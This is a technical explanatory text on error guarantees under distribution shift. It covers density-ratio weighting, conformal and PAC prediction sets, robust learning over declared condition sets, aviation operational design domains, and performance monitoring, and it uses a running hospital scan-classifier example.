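A distance bound summarises the change from P to Q in one number, so it has to assume that errors may fall where the change is greatest. A hospital can avoid this worst-case assumption if it knows each scan's density ratio, which is how common such scans are under Q relative to P. It can then estimate the error under Q without any labels from Q, by weighting each error on a labelled scan from P by that scan's ratio.

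### The weighting identity

Let L(x) be 1 if the classifier h is wrong about x and 0 otherwise. Summing over all inputs,

error_Q(h) = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × L(x) = E_P[w(x) L(x)],

where w(x) is the density ratio and E_P is the average over draws from P. The middle step only multiplies and divides by P(x). The three-kinds example already used this identity for each kind of scan.

The identity requires covariate shift, because it uses labels from P to decide whether h is wrong under Q. It also requires every input possible under Q to be possible under P. If 5% of scans under Q were of a kind that never occurs under P, the weighted average would leave them out, and the true error could be up to 5 percentage points higher. Finally, the ratios must be known.

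Sometimes a hospital knows only the total error under P and a summary of the ratios. The largest ratio, 20, gives the earlier bound of 48%. The second moment of the ratio, E_P[w²], gives another. In the example it is 0.50²/0.90 + 0.30²/0.09 + 0.20²/0.01 = 5.28, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

error_Q(h) ≤ √(E_P[w²] × error_P(h)) = √(5.28 × 0.024) = 35.6%.

The second-moment bound can be higher than the largest-ratio bound. If the error under P is 0.1%, the largest-ratio bound is 2% and the second-moment bound is 7.3%. But the second moment can be finite even when the ratio has no upper limit.

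### Effective sample size

With 10,000 labelled scans from P, the hospital can estimate the error under Q by averaging w(x)L(x) over the sample. The estimate's expected value is the true error, 15.5%, and its standard error is 1.6 percentage points. About 100 of the 10,000 scans are rare, but they account for 96% of E_P[w²L], which determines nearly all of the variance. Each misread rare scan raises the estimate by 0.2 points, while a misread routine scan raises it by less than 0.006. The estimate therefore changes noticeably if the sample contains a few more or fewer rare scans.

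About 530 labelled scans from Q would give the same precision. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, estimates such an effective sample size from the weights alone:

(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

For a large sample this is about m/E_P[w²], or 1,900 scans in the example. That figure is too high here because the formula doesn't account for where the errors occur, and this classifier errs most on the scans with the largest weights. If the hospital can sort its scans by kind, it can instead measure the error rate on each kind and average the three rates, weighted by Q's proportions. This reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point, because the number of rare scans in the sample then affects only how precisely the hospital knows their error rate.

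A standard error is not yet a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives one, but its margin grows in proportion to the largest weight, from 1.2 points for an unweighted test to 24.5. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use the second moment as well. For a fixed classifier and a largest ratio M, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

error_Q(h) ≤ weighted error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ)/m).

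With 10,000 scans and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.0 points, so a weighted error of 15.5% gives a bound of 21.5%. They also prove a lower bound with the same kind of dependence on the second moment, so no proof could remove that dependence in general.

### Ratios without an upper limit

Weighting can be impractical even when P and Q have overlapping support. Cortes and colleagues consider a single numerical feature that is normally distributed with mean 0 under both, but has a standard deviation of 1 under P and 10 under Q. Every value is possible under both distributions, but a sample of 10,000 from P will contain, on average, fewer than one value that is more than 4 from the mean, while about 69% of values under Q lie that far out. If the sample contains a value of 4, its weight is about 2,750 times that of a value at the mean, so one example can decide which classifier the learner chooses.

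For normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the standard deviation under P is more than about 0.71 times that under Q. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit with simulated points in a plane. The weighted learner's error fell fairly quickly when the ratio of standard deviations was 0.75, but was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples when the ratio was 0.3.

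A guarantee also holds for unbounded ratios with a finite second moment, but its margin shrinks in proportion to m^(−3/8), apart from logarithmic factors, which is slower than m^(−1/2). Halving the margin therefore takes more than six times as many examples instead of four. Capping large ratios reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it. If the hospital capped every ratio at 10, the standard error would fall to 0.8 points, but the estimate would centre on 9.5% instead of 15.5%.

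### Training with weights

The same weights can be used to choose a classifier during training. Suppose a second classifier errs on 4% of routine scans, 5% of unusual ones and 10% of rare ones. Its error is 4.2% under P and 5.5% under Q. Minimising the ordinary training error selects the original classifier, whose ordinary error is 2.4%, but minimising the weighted error selects the second.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this kind of weighting in 2000 for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the model under which the observed labels are most probable. His analysis also explains when weights are unnecessary. As Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*, if the class of models contains the true probabilities of the labels given each input, those probabilities have the best expected likelihood at every input, and therefore under any distribution of inputs. With enough data, the unweighted method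 finds them if P covers the inputs well, and weighting only adds variance. If no model in the class is right everywhere, the learner has to trade accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others, and the weights set that trade-off according to how often each input occurs under Q.

### Estimating the ratios

In practice the ratios must usually be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing makes the ratio sensitive to small errors in the denominator. If the hospital estimated the probability of a rare scan under P as 0.5% instead of 1%, the ratio would double to 40. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call this two-step approach naive and estimate the ratio directly.

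A classifier can also estimate w(x). Tibshirani and colleagues label the inputs from P as 0 and those from Q as 1, then train a classifier to estimate the probability p(x) that an input x came from Q. If the two samples are the same size, p(x)/(1 − p(x)) estimates w(x). In the three-kinds example, the odds that a rare scan came from Q are 0.20 to 0.01, so p(x) is about 95% and w(x) is 20.

Errors in the estimated ratios weaken the guarantee. If the hospital uses estimates ŵ, its weighted average can be off by up to E_P[|ŵ(x) − w(x)| L(x)], however many labelled scans it has. If it estimated the ratio for rare scans as 10, it would calculate an error of 9.5% under Q, the same result as capping. More unlabelled scans improve the estimates only under assumptions about how the ratio varies between inputs, because real scans hardly ever repeat.

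### Heavily trained neural networks

Weighting examples often has little lasting effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but for most ratios the weighted networks eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

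*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyses this fading in networks that can fit all their training examples. The usual training loss for an example falls roughly as e^(−z), where z is the margin by which the network favours the correct label. Multiplying that loss by 20 is the same as reducing the margin by ln 20, or about 3, because 20e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln 20)). Training keeps increasing the margins, so a difference of 3 matters less and less.

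The type of loss therefore matters. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used losses with exponential tails. If the loss fell as 1/z, a weight of 20 would have the same effect as dividing the margin z by 20, however large the margin grew. The title of *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) states a negative result for a wider family of methods; ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists early stopping and regularisation among the choices that change how much weights matter.

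These results concern training, but the weighting identity still holds for a trained network on a held-out test set. A hospital can therefore estimate the network's error under Q even if weighting the training examples did not reduce it.

### Conformal prediction

A hospital can also ask for a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is wrong only if it leaves out the true answer, and its coverage is the probability that it includes the true answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can build such sets from any model's predictions. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, might work as follows for a model that predicts the width of a tumour.

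1. Train the model on one set of scans and put aside n other labelled scans for calibration.
2. For each calibration scan, compute a score that measures how badly the prediction fits, such as the difference between the predicted and the true width.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1) from the bottom, rounding the rank up.
4. For a new scan, return every width whose score would be no greater than this threshold.

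With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3 millimetres, the answer for a new scan is the predicted width plus or minus 3 millimetres.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration scans and the new scan would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

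This 90% is an average over scans, so the coverage can change when the proportions of different scans change. If the intervals contain the true width for 92% of routine scans, 75% of unusual ones and 45% of rare ones, the coverage is 90% under P but 77.5% under Q. Requiring 90% coverage for every individual input would avoid this, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method with this property for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length wherever single inputs have probability zero.

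A real split of the data can also break exchangeability. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted how much the Democratic vote changed between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. They used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in 1,957 counties elsewhere, as a forecaster might on election night. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true change in only 74.3% of cases.

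### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift with known ratios, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. For a new input x, the score of calibration example i gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the unknown score of x. The threshold is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The proof uses the ratios to calculate how likely the new example is to have each score, instead of treating all ranks as equally likely. Only the relative sizes of the ratios matter, so the method does not need their overall scale.

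With few calibration examples, the method may give uninformative results for the inputs that have become more common. In the three-kinds example, 99 typical calibration scans have a total weight of about 99. For a new rare scan, the infinite score then has a weight of 20/119, or 17%. This exceeds 10%, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer. A finite threshold requires about 180 calibration scans.

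Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They simulated covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target of 90%.

| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True ratios | Shifted | 90.8% |
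| Estimated ratios | Shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without them. When the weights were the true ratios, the smaller effective sample size fully explained this extra variation. Estimating the weights with logistic regression and with random forests gave the same average coverage, but the test was favourable, with only five features and an artificial shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests sometimes estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which would have made its weight infinite, so the experimenters limited the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

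### PAC prediction sets

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new inputs, so an unlucky calibration sample can give sets with much lower coverage. PAC prediction sets limit this risk by guaranteeing, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, that the sets miss the true label for at most a fraction ε of new inputs. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends this guarantee to inputs from Q.

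1. A model gives each possible label a score, and the prediction set contains all labels with a score of at least τ. A higher τ gives smaller sets and more misses.
2. The method keeps each calibration example from P with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest ratio. The examples that remain are independent draws from Q.
3. It chooses the highest τ for which an exact binomial bound on the miss rate, calculated from the remaining examples, is at most ε.

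In the three-kinds example, step 2 keeps every rare scan, a sixth of the unusual ones and a thirty-sixth of the routine ones. Out of 10,000 scans, this leaves about 250 routine, 150 unusual and 100 rare ones, matching Q's proportions. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets may miss the true label of at most 38 of these 500 scans.

When the ratios are uncertain, the method uses an interval for each one. It assumes the upper end for every example whose label the set misses and the lower end for every other example, so the estimated miss rate is as high as the intervals allow. If all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ_w and the binomial bound has confidence 1 − δ_C, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ_C − δ_w.

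To obtain the intervals, Park and colleagues sort inputs into ten bins by their estimated ratio and compare how many inputs from P and Q fall into each bin. If the hospital had 10,000 unlabelled scans from each distribution, with 100 rare ones from P and 2,000 from Q, combining two 95% intervals would put the ratio for rare scans between about 16 and 26. This calculation assumes that all scans in a bin have nearly the same ratio. Park and colleagues allow for some variation with a smoothness parameter but have no systematic way to choose it. Ensuring that the assumption holds would generally require a number of bins that grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that the experiments could not verify.

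Those experiments used DomainNet, a collection of images from 345 classes in six styles. The model trained on all six styles, and the test images came from one. Calibration used 50,000 images, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives averages over 100 trials, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Test images | Unweighted PAC sets: misses | Weighted conformal: misses | Park and colleagues: misses |
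|---|---|---|---|
| All styles | 9.4% (10.5) | 9.9% (9.5) | 7.0% (17.0) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (5.9) | 9.7% (3.8) | 6.7% (6.1) |
| Sketches | 14.2% (13.1) | 11.6% (18.6) | 7.8% (40.3) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15.4) | 11.3% (30.0) | 7.6% (52.8) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36.4) | 11.4% (165.1) | 7.8% (216.4) |

Weighted conformal prediction missed its target on three of these styles even on average. Its guarantee rules this out when the true ratios are used, which suggests that the misses came from errors in the estimated ratios, for which the method makes no allowance. Park and colleagues' method kept its error rate below 10% on every style, but its sets were larger. On infographics, where the underlying model was wrong about 71% of the time, an average set contained 216 of the 345 labels. A simpler method based only on the largest ratio produced even larger sets, with 125 labels per set on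 paintings and all 345 on infographics.

Park, Dobriban and colleagues use an image of a sea turtle to illustrate the difference on a poster for the same paper. The unweighted set contained only "brain", while their set contained "brain" and "sea turtle".

They also tested images that P could not have produced, such as ImageNet photographs with added blur and noise. The unweighted sets missed 12.7% of the labels, and their weighted sets missed 6.1%. The ratios exist in this test only because the network had learned features in which the two kinds of image overlap. Matching features do not ensure matching labels, as with the scanners on which nodules look bright or dark, so the guarantee needs covariate shift to hold for the features.

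Under label shift, the ratio depends only on the label, so there is one ratio per label instead of one per input. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the interval method to this simpler case. The main difficulty is estimating how common each label is under Q from unlabelled inputs.

### Gradual change

When a distribution drifts, each calibration example may come from a slightly different one, and nobody may know the ratios. Barber and colleagues instead give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance, for instance by its age. If the examples are independent, the coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most

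2 × Σ wᵢ TV(Dᵢ, D_new) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the distribution of calibration example i, including its label, and D_new is that of the new example. The proof considers what happens when the new example swaps places with a calibration example. If all the distributions are the same, the shortfall is zero, so fixed weights cost no coverage when they turn out to be unnecessary. Weights based on incorrectly estimated ratios offer no such assurance.

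For a single jump from P to Q, this bound is no better than the simple total variation argument. In the three-kinds example with equal weights, it allows a loss of coverage of up to 80 percentage points, or 64 in its sharper form, while the simple argument allows 40. The bound is more useful for slow drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each new example, and an example's weight is 0.99 to the power of its age, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points.

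After a sudden change, the same weights phase out the old data only gradually. The coverage loss could be as high as 37 percentage points after 100 new examples, but at most 5 after 300. Phasing out old data faster would shorten this period, but it would leave fewer effective examples and usually widen the intervals. If all weights were zero, every interval would be infinite, so no coverage would be lost.

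Barber and colleagues tested these weights on electricity transfers between New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999, aiming to cover 90% of the true values. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and weighting the scores raised this to 89.0%. Also weighting recent data more heavily when training the model gave 89.3% coverage and narrower intervals than either of the other methods. When they shuffled the data, which makes the examples exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

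Conformal prediction also assumes that the algorithm treats all examples alike. Training that depends on the order of the examples normally violates this assumption. Barber and colleagues handle this by randomly swapping the new example with a calibration example before fitting the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a more general framework based on weighted reorderings of the data. Barber and Tibshirani extended it in 2025 to algorithms that depend on order. The framework also covers localised methods, which give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input.

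## Guarantees over a declared set of conditions

Reweighting requires data from Q, but a company that sells a scan classifier often has to make promises before it knows which hospitals will buy the classifier. The company can instead declare a set U of distributions and give one error bound that holds for every Q in U. A hospital whose distribution lies outside U has no guarantee.

### The worst distribution in the set

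Distributionally robust learning judges a classifier h by its worst-case error,

the largest value of error_Q(h) over all Q in U,

and chooses the classifier in H for which this value is smallest.

Suppose the company declares that no scan will be more than 5 times as probable under Q as under P. In the worst case, Q makes every scan that the three-kinds classifier misreads exactly 5 times as probable, so the error is 5 × 2.4% = 12%. If the company also declares that only the proportions of the three kinds can change, Q can no longer pick out the misread scans within a kind. The worst Q then consists of 5% rare, 45% unusual and 50% routine scans, and the error is

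0.05 × 60% + 0.45 × 10% + 0.50 × 1% = 8%.

The Q in the original example is in neither set, because rare scans are 20 times as common under Q as under P. Its error of 15.5% exceeds both bounds. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 would include this Q, but the bounds would rise to 48% and 20%.

The choice of set also affects which classifier has the lower worst-case error. The alternative classifier from the discussion of weighted training errs on 4% of routine scans, 5% of unusual ones and 10% of rare ones. With a limit of 5, its worst-case error is about 21% if Q can reweight any scans, compared with 12% for the original classifier. If Q can change only the proportions of the three kinds of scan, its worst-case error is 4.8%, compared with 8% for the original. Robust training over the larger set, which allows any reweighting within the limit, would select the same classifier as ordinary training,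 because the worst-case error is 5 times the error under P, capped at 100%.

### Distances, groups and transformations

The table lists several ways a company can describe U, the guarantee each gives for a fixed classifier, and the labelled data the company needs to calculate that guarantee.

| Distributions in U | Worst-case error | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most B | At most B × error under P | One sample from P |
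| Total variation distance at most r | At most error under P + r | One sample from P |
| Any mixture of k groups | Highest error on any group | A sample from each group |
| Any of k transformations of P | Highest error after any transformation | One sample from P, transformed k times |

For sets based on distance, the guarantee is easy to calculate, but the limit on distance is hard to justify. If the density ratio is at most 5, the test-set bound of 3.6% derived earlier becomes a guarantee of 18%. But a company that has never seen a scan from a new hospital can hardly know whether the ratio there will be 5 or 50.

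Groups are easier to describe. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its groups, so it never exceeds the error on the worst group. The three-kinds classifier's worst-group error is 60%, which it would reach at a clinic that sees only rare scans. If the company tests 1,000 scans of each kind and allows for three bounds at once, the margin is 4.5 percentage points, so 600 errors on the rare scans would guarantee an error of at most 64.5% on every mixture. To guarantee a lower error, the company would have to limit the proportion of rare scans.

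Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe the set by what could happen to each input. A transformation T might rotate every scan by five degrees or make it darker, and each scan keeps its label. If T(P) is the resulting distribution, their learner aims for a classifier h with

error_T(P)(h) ≤ OPT + ε for every T in the declared set,

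where OPT is the smallest worst-case error that any rule in H can achieve.

The company can apply the transformations itself, so it can use each labelled scan for all of them. With 10,000 scans, a held-out test has a margin of 1.2 percentage points for one distribution and only 2.2 for a thousand transformations. A thousand groups would require 10 million labelled scans for the same margin. Montasser and colleagues attribute this advantage to knowing the transformations in advance, not to a better way of learning.

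For infinite sets of transformations, the number of training examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the rules "transform the input, then apply h". This can be far larger than the VC dimension of H alone. But it is no larger if the transformations are linear, such as shifting or masking an image, and H is a class of neural networks whose first layer can apply any linear map. A linear transformation followed by such a layer is another linear map, so the combined network already belongs to H. Montasser and colleagues also include convolutional networks in this case, but the argument does not directly apply to them, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere and cannot represent every linear map.

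OPT can be large no matter how many examples are available. Suppose half of all images show a 6 and half show a 9, and each digit looks exactly like the other upside down. The declared set contains both upright and upside-down images. An upside-down 6 keeps its label but looks like an upright 9. Every rule's error rates on upright and upside-down images therefore add up to 100%, so its worst-case error is at least 50%.

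If no classifier can do well under one condition, the worst-case error can also hide differences between classifiers under the others. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all of them. Both have the same worst-case error. They propose instead that a learner maximise the number of transformations under which its error is low, or minimise the largest gap between its error and the lowest achievable under the same transformation. The first classifier does better on both measures, but a buyer would still need to know which condition has the 49% error.

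Developers often just add transformed copies to the training data. This is enough if some rule in H is perfect under every transformation. Otherwise, training on all the copies minimises the average error across transformations rather than the worst. For a finite set of transformations, Montasser and colleagues correct this by retraining repeatedly, with more weight on the transformations where the latest classifiers did badly. With 100 transformations and ε = 0.05, their theorem requires about 14,700 rounds of training, and the guarantee applies to a classifier picked at random from all the rounds.

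Transformations cannot represent an outbreak that makes a disease more common, because each input keeps its label and the proportion of positive scans is therefore the same under T(P) as under P. Montasser and colleagues suggest that a rich enough set of transformations can represent any covariate shift, since under mild conditions some map turns one distribution of numerical inputs into any other. But such a map may turn a healthy scan into one that shows a nodule, which would make the old label wrong.

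The guarantee also assumes that one transformation applies to all inputs. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of scans when they are darkened and a different 5% when they are brightened. Its worst-case error over the two transformations is 5%, but an attacker who picks the worse one for each scan can cause errors on 10%.

### Environments as a sample

A list of transformations is unlikely to include everything that differs between hospitals. A company can instead treat hospitals as random draws from a population and ask how often its classifier would fail in a new hospital. Each hospital then counts as a single example, however many scans it supplies.

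Let p be the proportion of hospitals in which the classifier fails, by a criterion fixed in advance. The calculation is the same as for a rule with no violations in its examples. If the classifier passes in all of k independently drawn hospitals, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Hospitals, all passed | Upper bound on the proportion that fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
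| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the classifier fails in one hospital, the company needs 93 hospitals instead of 59 to reach the 5% bound. Studies in five hospitals are therefore weak evidence about a sixth, even if each contributed a million scans. Real studies also rarely draw hospitals at random. University hospitals may be more willing to take part than small clinics, and five hospitals that share a scanner model and a training programme provide little more evidence than one of them would.

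In robotics, simulators make environments cheap. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs in different positions and treated each mug as one example in a PAC-Bayes bound. The PAC-Bayes bound described earlier concerns an average over random weights, but theirs applies to the single network drawn for use. Its margin is

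√((D₂ + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³))/(2m)),

where m is the number of environments and D₂, which is never negative, measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. They report with 99% confidence that the arm fails on at most 10% of new mugs from the same simulator. That figure cannot come from this formula, whose margin is at least 14 percentage points for 500 mugs.

### Training for invariance

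A company with data from several environments can try to train a classifier that relies only on features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. Suppose technicians in two hospitals put a marker on scans that worry them. The marker agrees with the correct label for 95% of scans in one hospital and 85% in the other, while the shape of the spot on the scan agrees with the label for 80% in both. A classifier that relies on the marker is right for 90% of the pooled scans, so ordinary training leads to that classifier rather than one that relies on shape. In a third hospital, where technicians mark the scans they have cleared, the marker-based classifier might be right for only 10%.

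Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that give the same best probability estimates in every training environment. The marker does not meet this condition, because the best estimate based on it is 95% in one training hospital and 85% in the other. A classifier based on the shape, which does meet the condition, would be right for 80% of scans in each of the three hospitals.

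The method fails if the training environments do not differ in the relevant way. Had the marker been right for 90% of scans in both hospitals, the data would not have distinguished it from an invariant feature. Montasser and colleagues point out that arguments about unseen environments require a causal model, an assumption about how the features and labels arise. They also cite work showing that ordinary training sometimes does better in new environments, and that the method is sensitive to finite samples. If a feature is right 90% of the time in both hospitals, the difference between its measured accuracies on 100 scans from each has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so chance alone can make an invariant feature look unstable.

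Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods for unseen environments in 2020 and found that ordinary training, tuned with equal care, matched the specialised methods. This shows that having several environments and a method designed to use them is not enough to improve performance on a new one, though it does not refute the reasoning in the marker example.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on a related problem. It adapts language models that choose between fixed options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message, to a series of new datasets. Unlike the third hospital in the example, each new dataset came with labelled examples. The method replays old examples and rejects updates without a clear benefit. With a small model, it reached an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With a larger model, ordinary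 fine-tuning did slightly better (81.2% to 79.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Operational design domains in aviation

Regulators tend to declare conditions in engineering terms instead of as a set of distributions. The framework of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires an operational design domain for the part of an aviation system that contains a learned model. This domain states the part's operating conditions. For a camera system that guides landings, it might specify ranges of altitude, visibility, daylight and runway width.

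EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its topics include whether the training and verification data are correct, complete and representative, and whether the system is robust and free of unintended behaviour. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, and following it does not ensure approval.

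EASA started a research project, MLEAP, to find workable ways of meeting the more difficult objectives. The project studied guarantees on generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. Its three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection in maintenance. The final report, from May 2024, proposes a development pipeline that puts EASA's process into practice.

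For a large neural network, error bounds computed from the training data are often vacuous, so a numerical guarantee must usually come from held-out tests under the declared conditions. These tests need a lot of data when the permitted error rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs on fewer than one image in 100,000, a developer must test it on about 300,000 independent images and find no errors.

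In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal contains general standards. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), will apply them to individual areas of aviation. AVweb also reports that EASA updated its concept paper in June 2026 to include reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and advanced automation.

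### Coverage and frequency

A developer can check coverage by dividing each condition in the domain into ranges and counting the test examples in every combination of ranges. Ten conditions with five ranges each have almost 10 million combinations, so few developers could test them all. But there are only 1,125 pairs of ranges from different conditions, such as low sun with a wet runway, and every test image covers 45 of them. Testing all pairs is therefore feasible, although it can miss a failure that requires low sun, a wet runway and a narrow runway together.

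A high count can also be misleading. Ten thousand video frames from one landing all show the same approach to the same runway, so they are closer to one independent example than to ten thousand. A coverage check counts only the listed conditions, so if the domain does not mention the camera model, a test set recorded with one camera model can still pass.

A test set can cover every condition without matching how often each one occurs in use. In the three-kinds example, P and Q both include all three kinds of scan. A test set with equal numbers of each kind would too, but the error on it would be 23.7%, well above the error under either P or Q. A balanced set is useful for measuring the error on rare scans, but its average error predicts the error in use only if the three kinds are equally common there.

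A developer can handle this by reporting an error rate for each condition, which each user weights by their own frequencies. The declaration can instead limit the frequencies. Without such limits, the only bound that holds throughout the domain is the error under the worst condition, 60% in the example.

### Monitoring results in use

A declared set is an assumption about the conditions a system will meet, and monitoring can provide evidence that it was wrong. A system can directly check measurable conditions in its operational design domain, such as altitude, but differences the domain doesn't list are harder to notice. *CoDANN II*, a study by EASA and the aircraft neural-network developer Daedalean, treats out-of-distribution inputs as part of the safety assessment and considers run-time monitoring for a system that detects other air traffic.

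Farid and colleagues detect changes in distribution by monitoring a robot's results instead of its inputs. They start from an upper bound on the robot's expected cost under its training distribution, where the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. If the robot's costs in use are well above that bound, its surroundings have probably changed in a way that affects its performance.

1. Run the robot in n new environments and calculate its average cost.
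2. Subtract √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) to allow for chance.
3. If the result is still above the upper bound, declare a harmful shift.
4. If the average cost plus a similar margin is no higher than a lower bound on the training cost, declare that performance is no worse than in training.
5. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

If the upper bound fails to hold with probability at most δ, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. With δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.04 and an upper bound of 10%, two failures in two runs are enough to trigger the alarm. If the robot fails in 30% of runs, the alarm typically takes about 41 runs. In the experiments, a robot arm trained on mugs triggered the alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on real hardware.

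The same test works for the three-kinds classifier. The upper bound on its error is 3.6% and its error under Q is 15.5%, so a hospital would typically need about 106 labelled scans to detect the change, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

The detector of Farid and colleagues ignores changes that do not affect performance. In simulated drone flights, it raised no alarms for irrelevant changes, while two common methods based on the network's outputs did. However, it has to measure how well each run went. This can be done immediately when a robot tries to lift a mug, but a hospital may not discover a missed nodule for years.

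The guarantee holds for one check after a fixed number of runs. If someone checks after each of ten runs and stops at the first alarm, the union bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 41%. Dividing δ′ between the ten checks restores the 5% bound, but the detector then needs four failures in a row to raise an alarm instead of two.

A false-alarm rate of 5% also does not mean that 95% of alarms are genuine, although Farid and colleagues interpret it this way. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 robots have moved to more difficult surroundings and all 10 trigger alarms. At a rate of 5%, about 50 of the other 990 would too, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The absence of an alarm does not mean that nothing is wrong either, because a detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy both of the paper's error limits.

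### Known and unknown regimes

When results arrive too late, a system can monitor its inputs and outputs and withhold uncertain answers. Saeed and colleagues do this separately for each known regime, meaning a source of questions for which they have labelled examples. A risk score estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the system gives the answer only if the score is below a threshold. They certify the threshold in three steps.

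1. Use half of the labelled examples to fit the risk score and propose thresholds.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, use the other half to calculate an exact binomial upper bound, with 90% confidence, on the error rate among answered questions.
3. Stop at the first threshold whose bound is not below the target, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, answer nothing.

The procedure can fail only if the first threshold in the sequence that is truly too permissive passes its test. This happens with probability at most 10%, so no union bound over the thresholds is needed. The guarantee requires new questions to be exchangeable with the labelled examples from the same regime. Certifying an error rate below 10% requires at least 22 answered questions, even if all the answers are correct, and certifying one below 5% requires at least 45. With the 5% target, most runs that used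 only the original data for certification found no acceptable threshold, and the system refused nearly everything.

The system assigns each question to the nearest known regime, based on the model's internal representation of the question's text. If no regime is near enough, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the original data and the other on two substitute datasets. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they only counted how often the error rate exceeded the target on nine unfamiliar or altered datasets, with three training runs each.

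| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 33% | 60% |
| Average error rate on answered questions | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests in which the error rate exceeded the 10% target | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Some tests exceeded the target, even though the averages look reassuring. Sorting questions by regime also contributed little. Applying the stricter threshold to every question reduced the number of tests above the target to 3 and 2, but this rule was identified only after the results were known.

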